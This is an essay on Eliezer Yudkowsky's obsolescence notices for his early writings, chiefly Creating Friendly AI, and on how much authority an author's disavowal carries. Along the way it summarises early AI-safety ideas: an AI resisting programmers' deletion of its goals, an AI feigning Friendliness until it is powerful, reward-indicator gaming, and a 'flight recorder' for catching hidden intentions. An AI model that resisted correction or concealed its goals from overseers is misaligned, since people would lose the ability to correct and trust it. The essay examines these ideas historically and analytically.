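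Yudkowsky expressed regret more directly in his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He blamed his younger self for failing to say "Stop", even after noticing the problem of Friendly AI. He thought he had mostly flinched from not being able to say he was ready to start coding, and had not grasped, "on a gut level", that nature was allowed to kill him.

By this account he already knew about the problem in 2001, so his regret is about how he responded to it. The passage doesn't show that the technical claims in *Creating Friendly AI* were false. It does support the claim that he favoured going ahead in 2001, because the admission was against his own interest and documents from that year match it. His explanation of why he favoured it is harder to check, since it rests on his memory of his feelings seven years earlier.

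### Why the notices are so sweeping

Yudkowsky's motive for writing such broad notices affects what a reader can infer about any single claim. The participant in *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ* who spoke of "brand control" complained more broadly that Yudkowsky had condemned, deleted or refused to release a great many works, including some short introductions on the institute's website and an essay called *Algernon's Law*. The participant was an admirer and called these works excellent.

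The charge of brand control fits deleting a text better than labelling it obsolete, because a notice leaves the embarrassing material online for anyone to quote. The notice on *The Plan to Singularity* would have been poor image management, since it left the advice about evading regulations in place and drew attention to a more ambitious plan. The institute also reissued *Creating Friendly AI* under its new name with no warning at the front, which would be odd if it were trying to hide the text. The charge is more plausible for the blanket notices, which came later, give no reasons, and put some distance between Yudkowsky and views that would have embarrassed someone who now warned about AI.

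Other people in the thread saw no conflict between calling *Creating Friendly AI* obsolete and recommending it. One, who had published a lot that no longer reflected their own views, sympathised with Yudkowsky's insistence that the document was obsolete. They also reported that some people at the institute preferred its presentation of a few points to that in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, but declined to name those people, so the opinion is hearsay. Another participant thought everyone should read it as the work of a brilliant beginner who made many specific suggestions, and that nobody could understand the reasons for the later proposal without it. A third expected its answers to common objections to hold up even if its central method was flawed.

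Someone else offered a more mundane explanation, that "it is simplest to just say that it is obsolete". The institute's thinking kept changing and did not match any single paper, so a full answer would have been long and soon out of date. Busy authors often take this shortcut, so the notice need not reflect vanity or a principle.

Yudkowsky does have a principle that would produce the same result. When Horgan asked whether he was religious, he replied that people who make a mistake should avoid looking for some way in which they were a little right. It is wiser, he said, to say "Oops", admit that you were "not even a little right", and get on with your life. He was recommending this as humanity's attitude to religion, but applied to an old document, it would discourage the author from listing the parts that are still good.

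An author who disowns a whole text whenever he rejects any of its claims may still agree with most of it, so his notice is very weak evidence about any particular claim. Suppose a document makes twenty independent claims, and the author has a 20% chance of having come to reject each one. If he rejects a given claim, the notice is certain to appear. If he still accepts it, the notice will appear unless he also accepts the other nineteen, which has a probability of 0.8 to the power of 19, or about 1.4%. The notice is therefore almost equally likely in both cases, and seeing it raises the probability that he rejects the given claim from 20% to only about 20.2%.

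The numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence favors the old text. Many of Yudkowsky's early claims rested on his confidence that a superintelligence would turn out well, and they lost their support together when he lost that confidence. A blanket notice is better evidence against those claims than against, say, his explanation of why an AI need not resent its makers. To use the notice well, a reader has to work out which claims depended on the belief he gave up.

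It is also doubtful that Yudkowsky followed the rule consistently. He kept the strategies of *The Plan to Singularity* as a fallback, the theory of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* as a hypothesis about humans, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as roughly right. In the same interview he recommended his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which he called old and informal and "unfortunately probably still the best source out there". When he considered a single document, he was willing to find some good in it. Only the notices that cover many texts read like an "Oops", and he gave the interview long after writing his notes of 2000 and 2004. The rule may explain the blanket notices, but it would be a mistake to assume it explains all the others.

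### Changes recorded without the word "obsolete"

Some of the most informative retractions in these documents are passing remarks in the main text. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky mentioned that he had once intended to run the final program on many people's computers over the internet. This had been a major part of the plan, but he abandoned it because such a public project would be a tempting target for regulation and protest. His remark is at least as precise as the notice at the top of the page, though much less conspicuous.

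The *Principles* contain a similar remark. In an earlier draft, Yudkowsky had tried to make every principle an absolute test of who was a Singularitarian, but he had to hedge most of them until they stopped being interesting. He kept four as definitions and turned the rest into descriptions. This itemised retraction is easy to miss because the earlier draft is obscure.

Yudkowsky also gave up the word "Singularity" but kept the idea he had used it for. He told Horgan that the word had acquired too many incompatible meanings and that he had stopped using it. On the Singularity page, he told readers to forget the word, then restated the idea that technology would soon produce minds smarter than any human. Someone who searched his later writing for the term without finding it could wrongly conclude that he had abandoned the prediction.

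A dated update can spare readers much of this work. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors, and said that its views remained open to change. He added a note at the top, dated September 2012, saying that two people from the institute had posted responses, that he had answered them in the comments, and that he had added acknowledgements to his post. He did not say he had withdrawn any of his criticism. Readers can tell from the note that Karnofsky had seen the institute's replies by that date, and where to find his answers.

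## Creating Friendly AI compared with what replaced it

Neither of Yudkowsky's blanket notices gives a reason, so a reader who wants to know what he gave up in *Creating Friendly AI* has to compare each part of it with his later writing. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is the obvious place to start. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) briefly states the institute's position nine years after *Creating Friendly AI* and includes a numbered list of the main ideas in Friendly AI.

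The 2010 paper refers readers to Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, for a fuller account. It cites neither the 2001 document nor the 2004 one, so the chapter had apparently become the institute's reference for the term "Friendly AI". The copy of the 2010 paper now in circulation is a later edition, because its references include a web page accessed in May 2012.

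### Why an AI would not hit back

Yudkowsky began with what he thought was the most common mistake about AI, expecting it to have human motives. His main example is retaliation. A human who gets punched will punch back or make an effort not to. A young AI sees only an unexpected event to explain, and may conclude that it should stand somewhere else next time. If it understands people a little better, it may realize that the attacker meant to do damage, and ask whether there is some reason it needs to be punched.

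The AI would need several more ideas before it thought of hitting back. It would have to see that two people can be opponents, as in chess, each wanting to prevent whatever the other wants. It would have to know that people are less likely to hit someone who might hit back. Then it would have to decide that a punch was worth the trouble, which it probably isn't in front of a crowd already afraid of AI. Humans skip this reasoning because they evolved the instinct to hit back long before they could have worked out its purpose. Such an instinct has many parts that must fit together, and Yudkowsky's central claim is that machinery of this kind does not appear in source code unless somebody puts it there.

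He applied the same reasoning to selfishness, resentment of low status and self-serving beliefs. He explained self-serving beliefs by imagining four equally able candidates for chief of a tribe. The one who honestly overrates himself does best, because he can make large promises without lying to people who are good at detecting lies. Evolution therefore selects for honest mistakes in one's own favour. He thought an AI without that history had no more reason to favour itself than to favour a tadpole, although he allowed that a malfunction would more often focus on something inside the AI.

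One objection is that programmers might produce AI by artificial evolution and give it human instincts that way. Yudkowsky replied that they would have to reproduce the particular pressures that shaped humans. Evolving self-serving beliefs would require a society of AIs that could lie to each other and that showed hard-to-fake signs of sincerity. He expected an AI bred on cognitive tests to end up wanting to solve the tests, which could still be dangerous.

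In a footnote, Yudkowsky admitted that a fairly stupid AI might also find "punch back" in its memories of human literature, though it might just as easily try to strangle the attacker or burst into tears. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so the footnote fits them better than the main argument, which assumes that programmers design the AI's motives themselves.

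### Goals that depend on other goals

In Yudkowsky's terms, an AI wants a supergoal for its own sake and a subgoal only because it expects the result to serve a supergoal. Friendliness is the only supergoal in his design, so the AI values self-improvement only for the good that a more capable Friendly AI could do.

His most detailed example is an AI with a camera, a microphone and a monitor that assigns a value of 100 units to hearing a loud noise. During a thunderstorm, it notices that noises follow flashes of light and becomes 80% confident that the flashes cause them. If they do, it expects a flash to produce a noise 95% of the time. Flashing its own monitor is therefore worth 100 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 76 units, minus 1 unit for the flash itself.

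The AI flashes the monitor and hears nothing. It was certain to hear nothing if its theory was wrong, and only 5% likely to if the theory was right, so its confidence falls from 80% to about 17%. On the same figures, a second attempt is worth about 16, which is still enough to justify it. If that fails too, confidence drops to about 1%, the value of another flash falls just below the required 1, and the AI stops. (This leaves out the small chance of a real lightning bolt, which adds almost equally to both options.) The AI has learned from failure without anything like pain or frustration, because the value it gives a subgoal depends on how strongly it believes the subgoal will work.

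From this he drew a rule that programmers should never turn a means into an end. If they want the AI to work on improving itself instead of helping the people nearby, they should explain that a better AI will help more people later, and should not make self-improvement a supergoal. He warned that an AI for which smooth traffic was an end in itself might run over pedestrians to speed it up. The AI would do this without hostility, because it had never occurred to it that running people over was bad.

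### An AI that doubts its own goals

An AI that learns more about the world will drop a mistaken subgoal but not a mistaken supergoal. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with three supergoals whose programmers want to delete one. If the AI resists, its future self will pursue all three goals, and if it gives in, only two. It can judge these outcomes only by its present goals, so it should resist.

His solution was "external reference semantics", in which the AI treats its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself. Editing the description doesn't change what Friendliness is, just as editing a person's idea of the sky doesn't change the sky's colour. The AI treats what the programmers say about Friendliness as evidence that may improve the description. If an action has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the action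 has an 81% chance of being Friendly. The AI has a reason to keep listening to them, since it might learn what its description has left out.

An invented case using his figures shows how such an AI would respond to a programmer's mistake. A traffic-control AI is 90% sure that closing a pedestrian crossing would be Friendly. It expects its programmer to approve a Friendly action 80% of the time, and to approve an unFriendly one by mistake only 1% of the time. The programmer has forgotten that the crossing is the only safe way to a school, and approves the closure. The AI becomes 99.86% sure and closes the crossing.

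The next morning, the programmer sees the problem and says that the closure is unFriendly. By the AI's estimate, the programmer would say this about 90% of bad actions and one in 10,000 acceptable ones. If the AI treats the two statements as independent, the probability it assigns to the closure being wrong is now about 93%, and it reopens the crossing. An AI that had treated the original instruction as the definition of its goal would have had reason to keep the crossing closed and to stop the programmer from interfering.

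Yudkowsky knew that adding probabilities to a list of goals was not enough. If a number simply goes up or down when a programmer presses a key, the key presses can become the AI's real goal, even if the number is called a probability. To avoid this, the AI has to regard the programmers' words as caused by their knowledge of something else.

The arrangement also depends on the AI trusting its programmers, and its belief that they are trustworthy came from them. Suppose it reads about human nature and concludes there is at least a 0.2% chance that they have greatly overstated their confidence in everything. No reassurance from them can then raise its confidence above 99.8%. Catching them in a deliberate lie would be much worse, because it would cast doubt on whatever they had taught the AI about detecting lies. *Creating Friendly AI* therefore tells programmers not even to exaggerate. If only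 80 in 100 of the statements they call 99% certain are true, the AI will learn to treat "99%" as "80%".

### Correcting the programmers' reasons, and then the design

An AI that treats its programmers as a source of knowledge about Friendliness will eventually ask where that knowledge came from. Yudkowsky called anything that produces or alters a moral belief a "shaper". A shaper may be a principle, such as the equality of all people, or a deeper habit of thought, such as expecting a reason before one person is treated worse than another. In his design, which he called "shaper/anchor semantics", the AI learns these causes as well as the conclusions people draw from them.

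He had described a suitable case earlier in the document, when discussing ideal behaviour. On an imaginary planet, people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions want fewer accidents but disagree about which side is safer. An AI that had learned only one faction's conclusion would have no way to correct it, but one that knew the reason could keep the concern for safety, look up the accident figures, and overrule its teachers if they had the facts wrong.

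An "anchor" marks a judgement whose reasons the programmers cannot fully explain. They may tell the AI that some action is bad and support this with an argument that later turns out to be wrong. Instead of dropping the prohibition, as it would without the anchor, the AI supposes that there may be another, valid reason and looks for one, probably by asking the programmers more questions.

"Causal validity semantics" opens the AI's architecture to correction. The AI sees its code and goals as the end of a chain of causes that runs back through its programmers' intentions. A typing error, a bug or a bit flipped by radiation breaks the chain, and the AI treats the result as damage to repair. It treats a false idea in the programmers' theory the same way. If the programmers came to regret the whole design, including causal validity semantics, the AI should be able to agree and rewrite itself as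 they should have written it.

The principle behind this is that "effects cannot have greater validity than their causes". It gives the AI a good reason to distrust a goal that came from an accident. But Yudkowsky saw a problem with the principle, because tracing the causes back far enough leads to a point before life began when there was nothing valid to pass on. He considered several possible solutions and admitted that he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

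Yudkowsky illustrated the sequence with four comic dialogues. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI takes this to mean filling the universe with copies of the programmer. In the first, the AI's goal is fixed, so it sees no reason to accept a correction. In the second, its deeper goal is to satisfy the programmer, so it offers to rewire his brain. In the third, the AI has causal validity semantics and accepts the correction at once, but it has already transformed the Midwest. In the last, the AI has also had practice at catching its own mistakes, and it asks before it acts. Yudkowsky thus saw limited use in an AI's willingness to accept correction unless the AI also doubted itself before acting.

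Yudkowsky's opposition to regulation fits the rest of *Creating Friendly AI*, which left little for regulators to do. He wrote that if an AI stopped wanting to be Friendly, "you've already lost", and he had little faith in layers of external safeguards.

### What he went on believing

Several claims from 2001 reappear in the later texts with little change:

| Claim | In 2001 | Later |
|---|---|---|
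| AIs will not rebel out of resentment | Rebellion comes naturally only to evolved creatures that competed for rank in a tribe | 2010: primate-like resentment in robots belongs to science fiction |
| A dangerous AI may look safe | An AI whose goals had changed would feign Friendliness until it was superintelligent | 2010: unsafe AIs might imitate benevolence until they were powerful |
| An AI may pursue the sign of success instead of success | It may come to value an internal indicator | 2004: an AI with a reward button may fill the solar system with records of reward |
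| A list of rules is not enough | Programmers should build an AI that wants to learn what is Friendly | 2010: an AI may have to learn human values by watching people and asking questions |
| Arguing about the right values distracts from the design problem | It is "great fun" but worse than useless without a theory of how the AI learns | 2004: it is "easy, fun, and distracting" |

A repeated claim is good evidence that Yudkowsky still held it, because he wrote or co-wrote all three texts. It is weaker evidence that anyone took the idea from *Creating Friendly AI*. He could have worked it out again or repeated it from conversation, and his 2010 co-authors may have arrived at it another way.

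Creating Friendly AI, from 2001, puts the pedestrians killed without malice in a footnote, but by 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues had made indifference the main danger. They argued that human life needs energy and other scarce resources, and that an AI with almost any goal may find another use for those resources. They drew on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's work from 2007 and 2008 on the drives of advanced AI. The older argument about what not to fear became the introduction to this one.

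The prediction of a rapid takeoff also survived in a more cautious form. Yudkowsky planned for superintelligence within weeks or hours, partly for the same reason an engineer should design a bridge for much heavier traffic than anyone expects. He also thought an extremely fast takeoff was the most likely outcome. In 2010 the group wrote that the rate of improvement was hard to estimate, weighed diminishing returns against self-improvement, and concluded that several factors pointed to a high rate. The more cautious wording may have come from his co-authors.

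Creating Friendly AI contains a fairly detailed treatment, from 2001, of an AI that hides its goals from its makers, which a reader who skipped the document as obsolete would miss. This warning deserves more attention from historians than its place in the document suggests. Yudkowsky discussed it in connection with a "flight recorder", a tamper-proof record of every input to the AI, from which programmers could reconstruct its state at any moment. An AI that meant to hide something would have to form that intention at some point, and people could search the recording for that point years later with better tools. The AI would therefore have to evade every future method of inspection as well as the present ones. Yudkowsky thought the full version too expensive for a small institute and proposed a cheaper one, in which the AI helps to build a system that writes out its thoughts in readable form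 before it can act on them.

### What changed form

The definition of Friendliness has the clearest successor, because Yudkowsky presented *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as an update to it. In 2001 his working definition was "volition-based Friendliness", under which the AI would not do things to people against their will, would try to prevent others from doing so, and would otherwise try to fulfil requests. He expected this to settle most moral questions by leaving them to the individual.

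In 2004 Yudkowsky kept the word "volition" but changed its meaning. In his first example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in the new sense, is for box B. Yudkowsky then extended the idea from missing facts to faults of character. In this example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, though he also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. With less hatred he would be horrified by his own plan, so an AI that helped him would not be acting on his volition. Under the new definition, a request is one piece of evidence about what the person would want, whereas the AI of 2001 would normally try to fulfil it.

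The new proposal also shifted the focus from individuals to humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. It would act where those wishes agreed. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, so agreement would not mean a simple majority. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about.

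Creating Friendly AI already contained an early form of this idea. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to share the purposes of an idealised version of its programmer or, better, of an idealised altruistic human, because he thought the Singularity should be the work of humanity and not just of the people who built it. He also reused some of his vocabulary. In 2001 he used "renormalization" for the way a self-correcting AI would settle on a stable philosophy, and in 2004 he wrote that the process for extrapolating volition should be able to "renormalize" or replace itself.

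In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that an AI might do what people would have told it to do if they had its knowledge, speed of thought and ability to reflect. The wording is very close to that of the 2004 paper, but they cited the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium instead, in which people adjust their principles and their particular judgements until the two fit together. Someone tracing the idea through footnotes would go straight from 2010 to Rawls in 1971 and miss both of Yudkowsky's earlier versions.

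According to its author, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* updates the definition of Friendliness in *Creating Friendly AI*. It does not replace the whole work, though people often treat it as if it did. He had written in 2001 that the definition was only a very small part of designing a Friendly AI. The update does not show whether he still believed in external reference semantics or in anchors, so those who cite the 2004 paper as proof that he had dropped the old architecture need other evidence.

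Yudkowsky and colleagues kept much the same conclusion about regulation but argued for it differently. They mentioned that Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had proposed global restrictions on dangerous technologies, and replied that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give to whoever had it. They therefore concentrated on Friendly AI, but they also recommended research on international cooperation and on avoiding an arms race that the least careful competitor might win. These recommendations are very different from the advice about evading regulation in *The Plan to Singularity*, but the paper had several authors, so the change may not be entirely due to Yudkowsky.

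### A likely ancestor of corrigibility

The institute, by then called MIRI, later worked on what it called corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off even when its goals give it a reason to resist. The AI that counts its supergoals and refuses to lose one is a simple example of this problem. Yudkowsky's answer was to make the AI doubt that its stated goals were the right ones. These similarities alone don't show that corrigibility began in *Creating Friendly AI*.

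The resemblance between *Creating Friendly AI* and the later work on corrigibility does not prove that one led to the other. Anyone who thinks carefully about an AI with fixed goals is likely to notice that it will protect them, so different people could have noticed the problem independently, and Yudkowsky could have returned to it without drawing on his old solution. To show a direct link, a historian would need a citation of the 2001 document in the corrigibility work, a distinctive term taken from it, or a statement from someone who did the work. Without such evidence, it is safer to say that Yudkowsky described the problem in 2001 and that his institute took it up again later.

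The papers in between do not make this connection. In a 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues used the example of Gandhi, who does not want to kill anyone and so would refuse a pill that would make him want to. They wrote that most AIs should likewise keep their goals when they modify themselves, so the task is to choose an AI that prefers to be Friendly. In 2001 Yudkowsky had complained that an AI with a fixed description of its goal would be "too stable", because it would defend a mistaken goal as firmly as a good one. The 2010 paper treats stability as what makes Friendliness last, and does not discuss an AI that resists its programmers' attempt to repair a mistake in its goals.

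The two positions are compatible, because an AI could hold firmly to the aim of being Friendly while revising its idea of what that involves. The 2010 proposal that AIs learn human values by asking questions allows this. But someone who read only the 2010 paper would not learn that the institute's best-known theorist had once thought self-doubt essential to a safe AI.

Yudkowsky kept part of the idea in 2004. If humanity's wishes became too unpredictable or contradictory to extrapolate, the young AI would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or go through a controlled shutdown rather than guess. The 2001 AI asked for help because it expected to learn something about its goal, but the 2004 pause works more like a safety device and applies even if nobody has an answer.

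Creating Friendly AI also differs from what replaced it in treating deference as temporary. Yudkowsky thought it perfectly healthy for an AI to note that its programmers were probably wrong, and that it was going along with them only because it was young and could correct the matter when it had grown up. The AI cooperates for as long as it thinks the programmers know more about Friendliness than it does. External reference semantics is therefore not enough for a designer who wants an AI to accept shutdown even when it is confident, perhaps rightly, that it knows better.

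### Confidence that did not last

Of the claims in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky most clearly gave up his estimates of how well the design would work. He had written that the whole point of the architecture was to tolerate "ludicrous amounts of programmer error", and he had advised designers to aim to win "cleanly, easily, and with plenty of safety margin". He had also expected the extra programming needed for Friendliness to be small compared with the work of creating AI at all.

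Three years later he listed several easy ways to exterminate humanity by building a self-improving AI without understanding it. He said that more computing power made this easier but didn't help with Friendly AI, and that the open question was whether the human species could put up more than a "pathetic" defence. He now said the hard part was designing a framework for goals that didn't automatically wipe people out.

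His views changed most clearly on how an AI could learn what people value. In 2001 he suggested that, with an excellent architecture, programmers might in theory need no formal account of Friendliness. They could answer the AI's questions about particular cases, and even a teacher relying on gut instinct might succeed, though he added that this could go wrong in obvious ways. In 2004, one of his examples of the hard part was an AI trained to make people smile, which might end up wanting to cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces. He had described the same kind of misunderstanding in 2001, in the story of the AI that fills the universe with copies of its programmer, but there he used it to lead into a solution.

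He had also expected that it would matter very little who the programmers were. If they succeeded, he wrote, the result would be "not a Friendly AI, but *the* Friendly AI", whichever team had built it, because each AI would correct its makers' errors until all of them reached the same philosophy. In 2004 he imagined Fred, this time a hunter-gatherer, getting an education and designing an AI, and wrote that different possible futures of Fred would probably write different ones. This doesn't strictly contradict the earlier claim, because that claim was about where the AIs would end up, not the code they started from. But by 2004 he had a measure of how far a person's extrapolated wishes might scatter, and a plan in case humanity's wishes failed to converge.

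The 2004 list of routes to disaster includes a self-modifying system that is "probabilistic in nature" and keeps no fixed target. Unless Yudkowsky made the connection himself somewhere else, it is only a guess that he was condemning his own 2001 design, which had probabilistic supergoals and could rewrite its whole architecture. His example was directed evolution, a method he had already criticised in 2001. The 2001 design also had a fixed target through external reference semantics, namely whatever Friendliness turns out to be.

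Yudkowsky's confidence declined unevenly, and it kept declining after 2002, the notices' cutoff. In 2004, in a document that neither blanket notice covers, he still described the technical problem of keeping a well-specified goal intact while an AI rewrites itself as "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". By 2010 he and colleagues were proposing that problem as a research programme for theoretical computer scientists, who would begin with toy systems and extend them step by step to more realistic cases.

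"Obsolete" is therefore a poor guide to which pages of *Creating Friendly AI* a historian can leave out. Any history of these ideas should include its account of an AI that resists correction and its proposal that an AI should doubt its goals, whether or not later researchers took them from this paper. A few pages later, Yudkowsky predicts that such an AI would correct nearly any mistake its makers had built into it. That prediction is evidence of how confident he was in June 2001, and anyone who quotes his early statement of the problem should report it too.

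## How much say an author has over an earlier text

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky put a minus sign beside regulation. In a 2023 *Time* essay, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. He has plainly changed his mind, and in his notices he tells readers not to take the earlier document as his view. It is less obvious whether the notices should also affect how readers interpret the document or what they conclude about the young man who wrote it.

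An author's disavowal might have authority over three different things:

- what the author believes now
- what the author believed when he wrote the text
- what the text means

An author who writes "I never meant that" may be rejecting the view now, reporting what he thought years ago, or correcting someone's reading of his words. These are easy to confuse, and how far to believe him depends on which he is doing.

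### What the author believes now

An author knows his present opinions better than anyone else does, because he can consider a question and answer it, while others have to infer his answer from what he says and does. A disavowal reports his opinion, but it is also an act, like the warnings and promises that the philosopher J. L. Austin described. An author withdraws his endorsement of a text by writing that he no longer stands behind it. A critic who still thinks the text was right can defend it, but can't present that defense as the author's view.

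An author who disowns an earlier text may be insincere, and readers would have good reason to doubt him if he disowned a plan but kept carrying it out. The date of his statement also matters. By July 2026, Yudkowsky had added "I do not share his opinions" to his homepage. This is excellent evidence of his attitude at that time but much weaker evidence of his attitude in 2006, and it doesn't specify which opinions he meant.

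### What the author believed when he wrote it

The author's account of his past beliefs is one source of evidence among several. He may remember doubts he never wrote down. But he is relying on memory, which experiments have found to be a poor guide to past opinions, and his new view gives him a motive to slant his account. Letters and mailing list messages from the time don't have these problems, though they show only what he was willing to tell someone.

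An earlier text can also be a poor guide to what its author believed. The poet W. H. Auden left "Spain", his 1937 poem about the Spanish Civil War, out of his collected shorter poems of 1966. In the foreword he objected to its closing lines, in which history can neither help nor pardon the defeated, because they equated goodness with success. He said he had never held this doctrine and had written the lines because they sounded effective. If so, a biographer who quotes them as Auden's creed is mistaken. But Auden gave this explanation almost thirty years after the poem, when he thought the doctrine wicked, so a careful biographer would look for letters from 1937 before accepting it.

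Historians make an author harder to understand when they look for a single system behind everything the author wrote. Quentin Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, called this the "mythology of coherence". His best example is the philosopher John Locke, whom historians label a liberal. Locke's earliest political writings defended a markedly authoritarian position, and Skinner remarked that Locke in his thirties would have repudiated the liberal views he held in his fifties. Usually the older author disavows the younger one's views. But both sets of views were Locke's, and a historian has no reason to treat either as representing what he thought at the other age.

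Skinner complained that when an author seems to contradict himself, interpreters seldom consider the simplest explanation, which is that he did. Readers make the same mistake with Yudkowsky when they explain away whatever in his 2001 text doesn't fit their picture of him.

In a later chapter, *Interpretation and the understanding of speech acts* (2002), Skinner described three ways to check a claim about what an author intended. The historian can ask whether the author held the beliefs that the intention requires, whether he had a motive, and whether he took the related positions one would expect. If Machiavelli meant to attack the use of mercenary armies when he wrote that they always undermine liberty, he should also have criticised the arguments in their favour. If he praised such armies elsewhere, something is wrong with the hypothesis.

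Yudkowsky's minus sign passes all three tests, because he expected regulation to be unworkable, wanted superintelligence quickly, and had already advised supporters to resist or evade legal limits. If he now said he had never really opposed regulation, his statement would have to be stronger evidence than all of this for us to believe it.

The last of these tests assumes that the author was fairly consistent, though the person who proposed it also warned against imposing coherence. The test is compatible with that warning if the historian applies it only to texts written at about the same time. For Yudkowsky in 2001, that may mean within a few months of each other.

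### What the text means

An author's authority over a text is most disputed when it comes to meaning. The critic W. K. Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley made the classic case against it in *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), where they denied that critics should judge a poem by what its author intended. They asked how a critic could find out what the poet had tried to do. If the poet succeeded, the poem shows it, but if he failed, the critic has to look outside the poem for evidence of an intention that never took effect. They concluded that a poem is "detached from the author at birth" and belongs to the public, as the language does.

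Wimsatt and Beardsley gave an example of how knowing about an author can mislead a reader. John Donne wrote that "Moving of th'earth brings harmes and feares". A critic who knew of Donne's interest in the new astronomy thought this referred to the earth's motion around the sun. They thought Donne meant an earthquake, because the earth's orbit is smooth and never stops, while in the next line people look back on what the event "did and meant". The critic's facts about Donne were correct, but they made him less attentive to the words. Someone who knows what Yudkowsky later came to fear can easily misread a sentence he wrote in 2001 in the same way.

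"The Intentional Fallacy" supports less than people sometimes take from it. Wimsatt and Beardsley were contrasting poems with practical messages, which succeed only if the reader correctly infers the intention. *Creating Friendly AI* is closer to a practical message, because Yudkowsky wanted programmers to build something. Wimsatt and Beardsley also allowed critics some use of the private meanings that an author or his circle gave to words. A reader who doesn't know how the Extropians used "Singularity" will misunderstand much of Yudkowsky's early work. But evidence of those meanings dates from the time of writing, so it gives no special authority to what an author says decades later.

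Wimsatt and Beardsley also discussed a remark by the philosopher Curt Ducasse that applies well to obsolescence notices. An artist may reject an early attempt because it failed to express him, or because it succeeded and he disowned the self he saw in it. Likewise, an author who calls a text obsolete may think he put his ideas badly, or that he put them well but they were wrong. In the second case, the text is still a good record of what he used to think.

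In a chapter translated as *Motivos, intenciones e interpretación* (2009), Skinner argued that the debate had confused several senses of "meaning". One can ask what the words mean, what the work means to a particular reader, or what the writer meant by what he said. He thought Wimsatt and Beardsley had confused what the words mean with what the writer meant by them.

Skinner borrowed the example of a policeman who tells a skater that the ice over there is very thin. Any English speaker knows what the sentence means, but to understand the policeman, you also have to know that he is giving a warning. Similarly, someone who reads the 2010 target in *The Plan to Singularity* as a forecast understands every word but misses that Yudkowsky was setting a deadline.

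An author has a reasonable claim to be heard about what he was doing in a text, but a much weaker claim over what its words mean. Skinner agreed with the critics of intention that a text may mean something its author did not intend, and that any complex text contains more meaning than its author could have intended. He also accepted that readers are sometimes right to discount a writer's own statements about his intentions.

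One of his rules is that nobody can have meant something "which they could never be brought to accept as a correct description" (quoted in Georgescu 2025, *What's wrong with getting things right*). The rule concerns what the person who wrote the text *could* have accepted, so a living author can't veto a description just by refusing to accept it now. The Yudkowsky of June 2001 would surely have accepted "opposes regulation" as a description of what he had just published. If he refused to accept it today, that would be a reason to check again, but it would not show that the description was wrong.

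Philosophers still disagree about the rule. The historian of philosophy Christia Mercer proposed a milder version, which asks historians only to consider whether past thinkers would recognise the ideas attributed to them. She wanted to avoid any appeal to intentions. Georgescu argues that she can't, because nobody can grasp what an author thought without knowing what the author was doing in saying it. Georgescu also argues that historians should give up Skinner's version. If Georgescu is right, authors no longer even appear to have a veto over how historians interpret their work.

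The rule was mainly a defence against reading later ideas back into earlier texts. Skinner mocked historians who praised Locke for anticipating George Berkeley, a later philosopher, since Locke can't have intended to contribute to a theory that did not yet exist. He called such claims meaningless, which seems too strong. Åsard's survey *Quentin Skinner and His Critics* is more moderate, allowing a historian to call Locke a founder of liberalism as long as the historian doesn't claim that Locke intended to be one. The same caution applies to calling *Creating Friendly AI* a work on corrigibility, a research programme that did not exist when it was written.

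### Which version counts as the work

When an author has revised a work, editors must decide which wording to treat as the author's, because they have to print something.

In his influential essay *The Rationale of Copy-Text* (1950–51), the English bibliographer W. W. Greg advised editors to follow the earliest edition for spelling and punctuation, but to adopt later changes of wording that they believed were the author's. Printers used to change spelling and punctuation freely with each new edition, so the earliest edition is usually closest to the author's habits, though the author may have revised the wording later. Fredson Bowers extended the method to modern authors and made the author's final intention the editor's goal. The resulting text can differ from every earlier printing.

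G. Thomas Tanselle defended this goal but saw a difficulty with it. In *The Editorial Problem of Final Authorial Intention* (1976), he separated horizontal revisions, which improve a work as the author conceived it, from vertical revisions, which try to turn it into a different sort of work. A vertical revision produces a second work that does not replace the first.

Other editors rejected the goal altogether. Hans Zeller argued that changing even one word alters its relations to the rest, so each version is a separate whole. Donald Reiman proposed that editors print complete versions side by side instead of combining them. Auden's literary executor, Edward Mendelson, respected Auden's last wishes in his edition of the *Collected Poems* (1976), but a year later he published early versions of the discarded poems in *The English Auden*.

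The case for separate versions is much stronger if the reader wants evidence. Printing an author's final intentions makes sense when the aim is to present the work as the author wanted it read, but printing the *Principles* with their later revisions would ruin them as a source for January 2000. Tanselle's distinction between horizontal and vertical revision is still useful. The last corrections to *Creating Friendly AI* before its release were mostly horizontal, while *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is a separate work, whatever it updates. A notice of obsolescence is neither kind of revision, because it leaves the old wording unchanged. Even an editor following the author's final intentions therefore has nothing new to print.

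### Augustine and Wittgenstein

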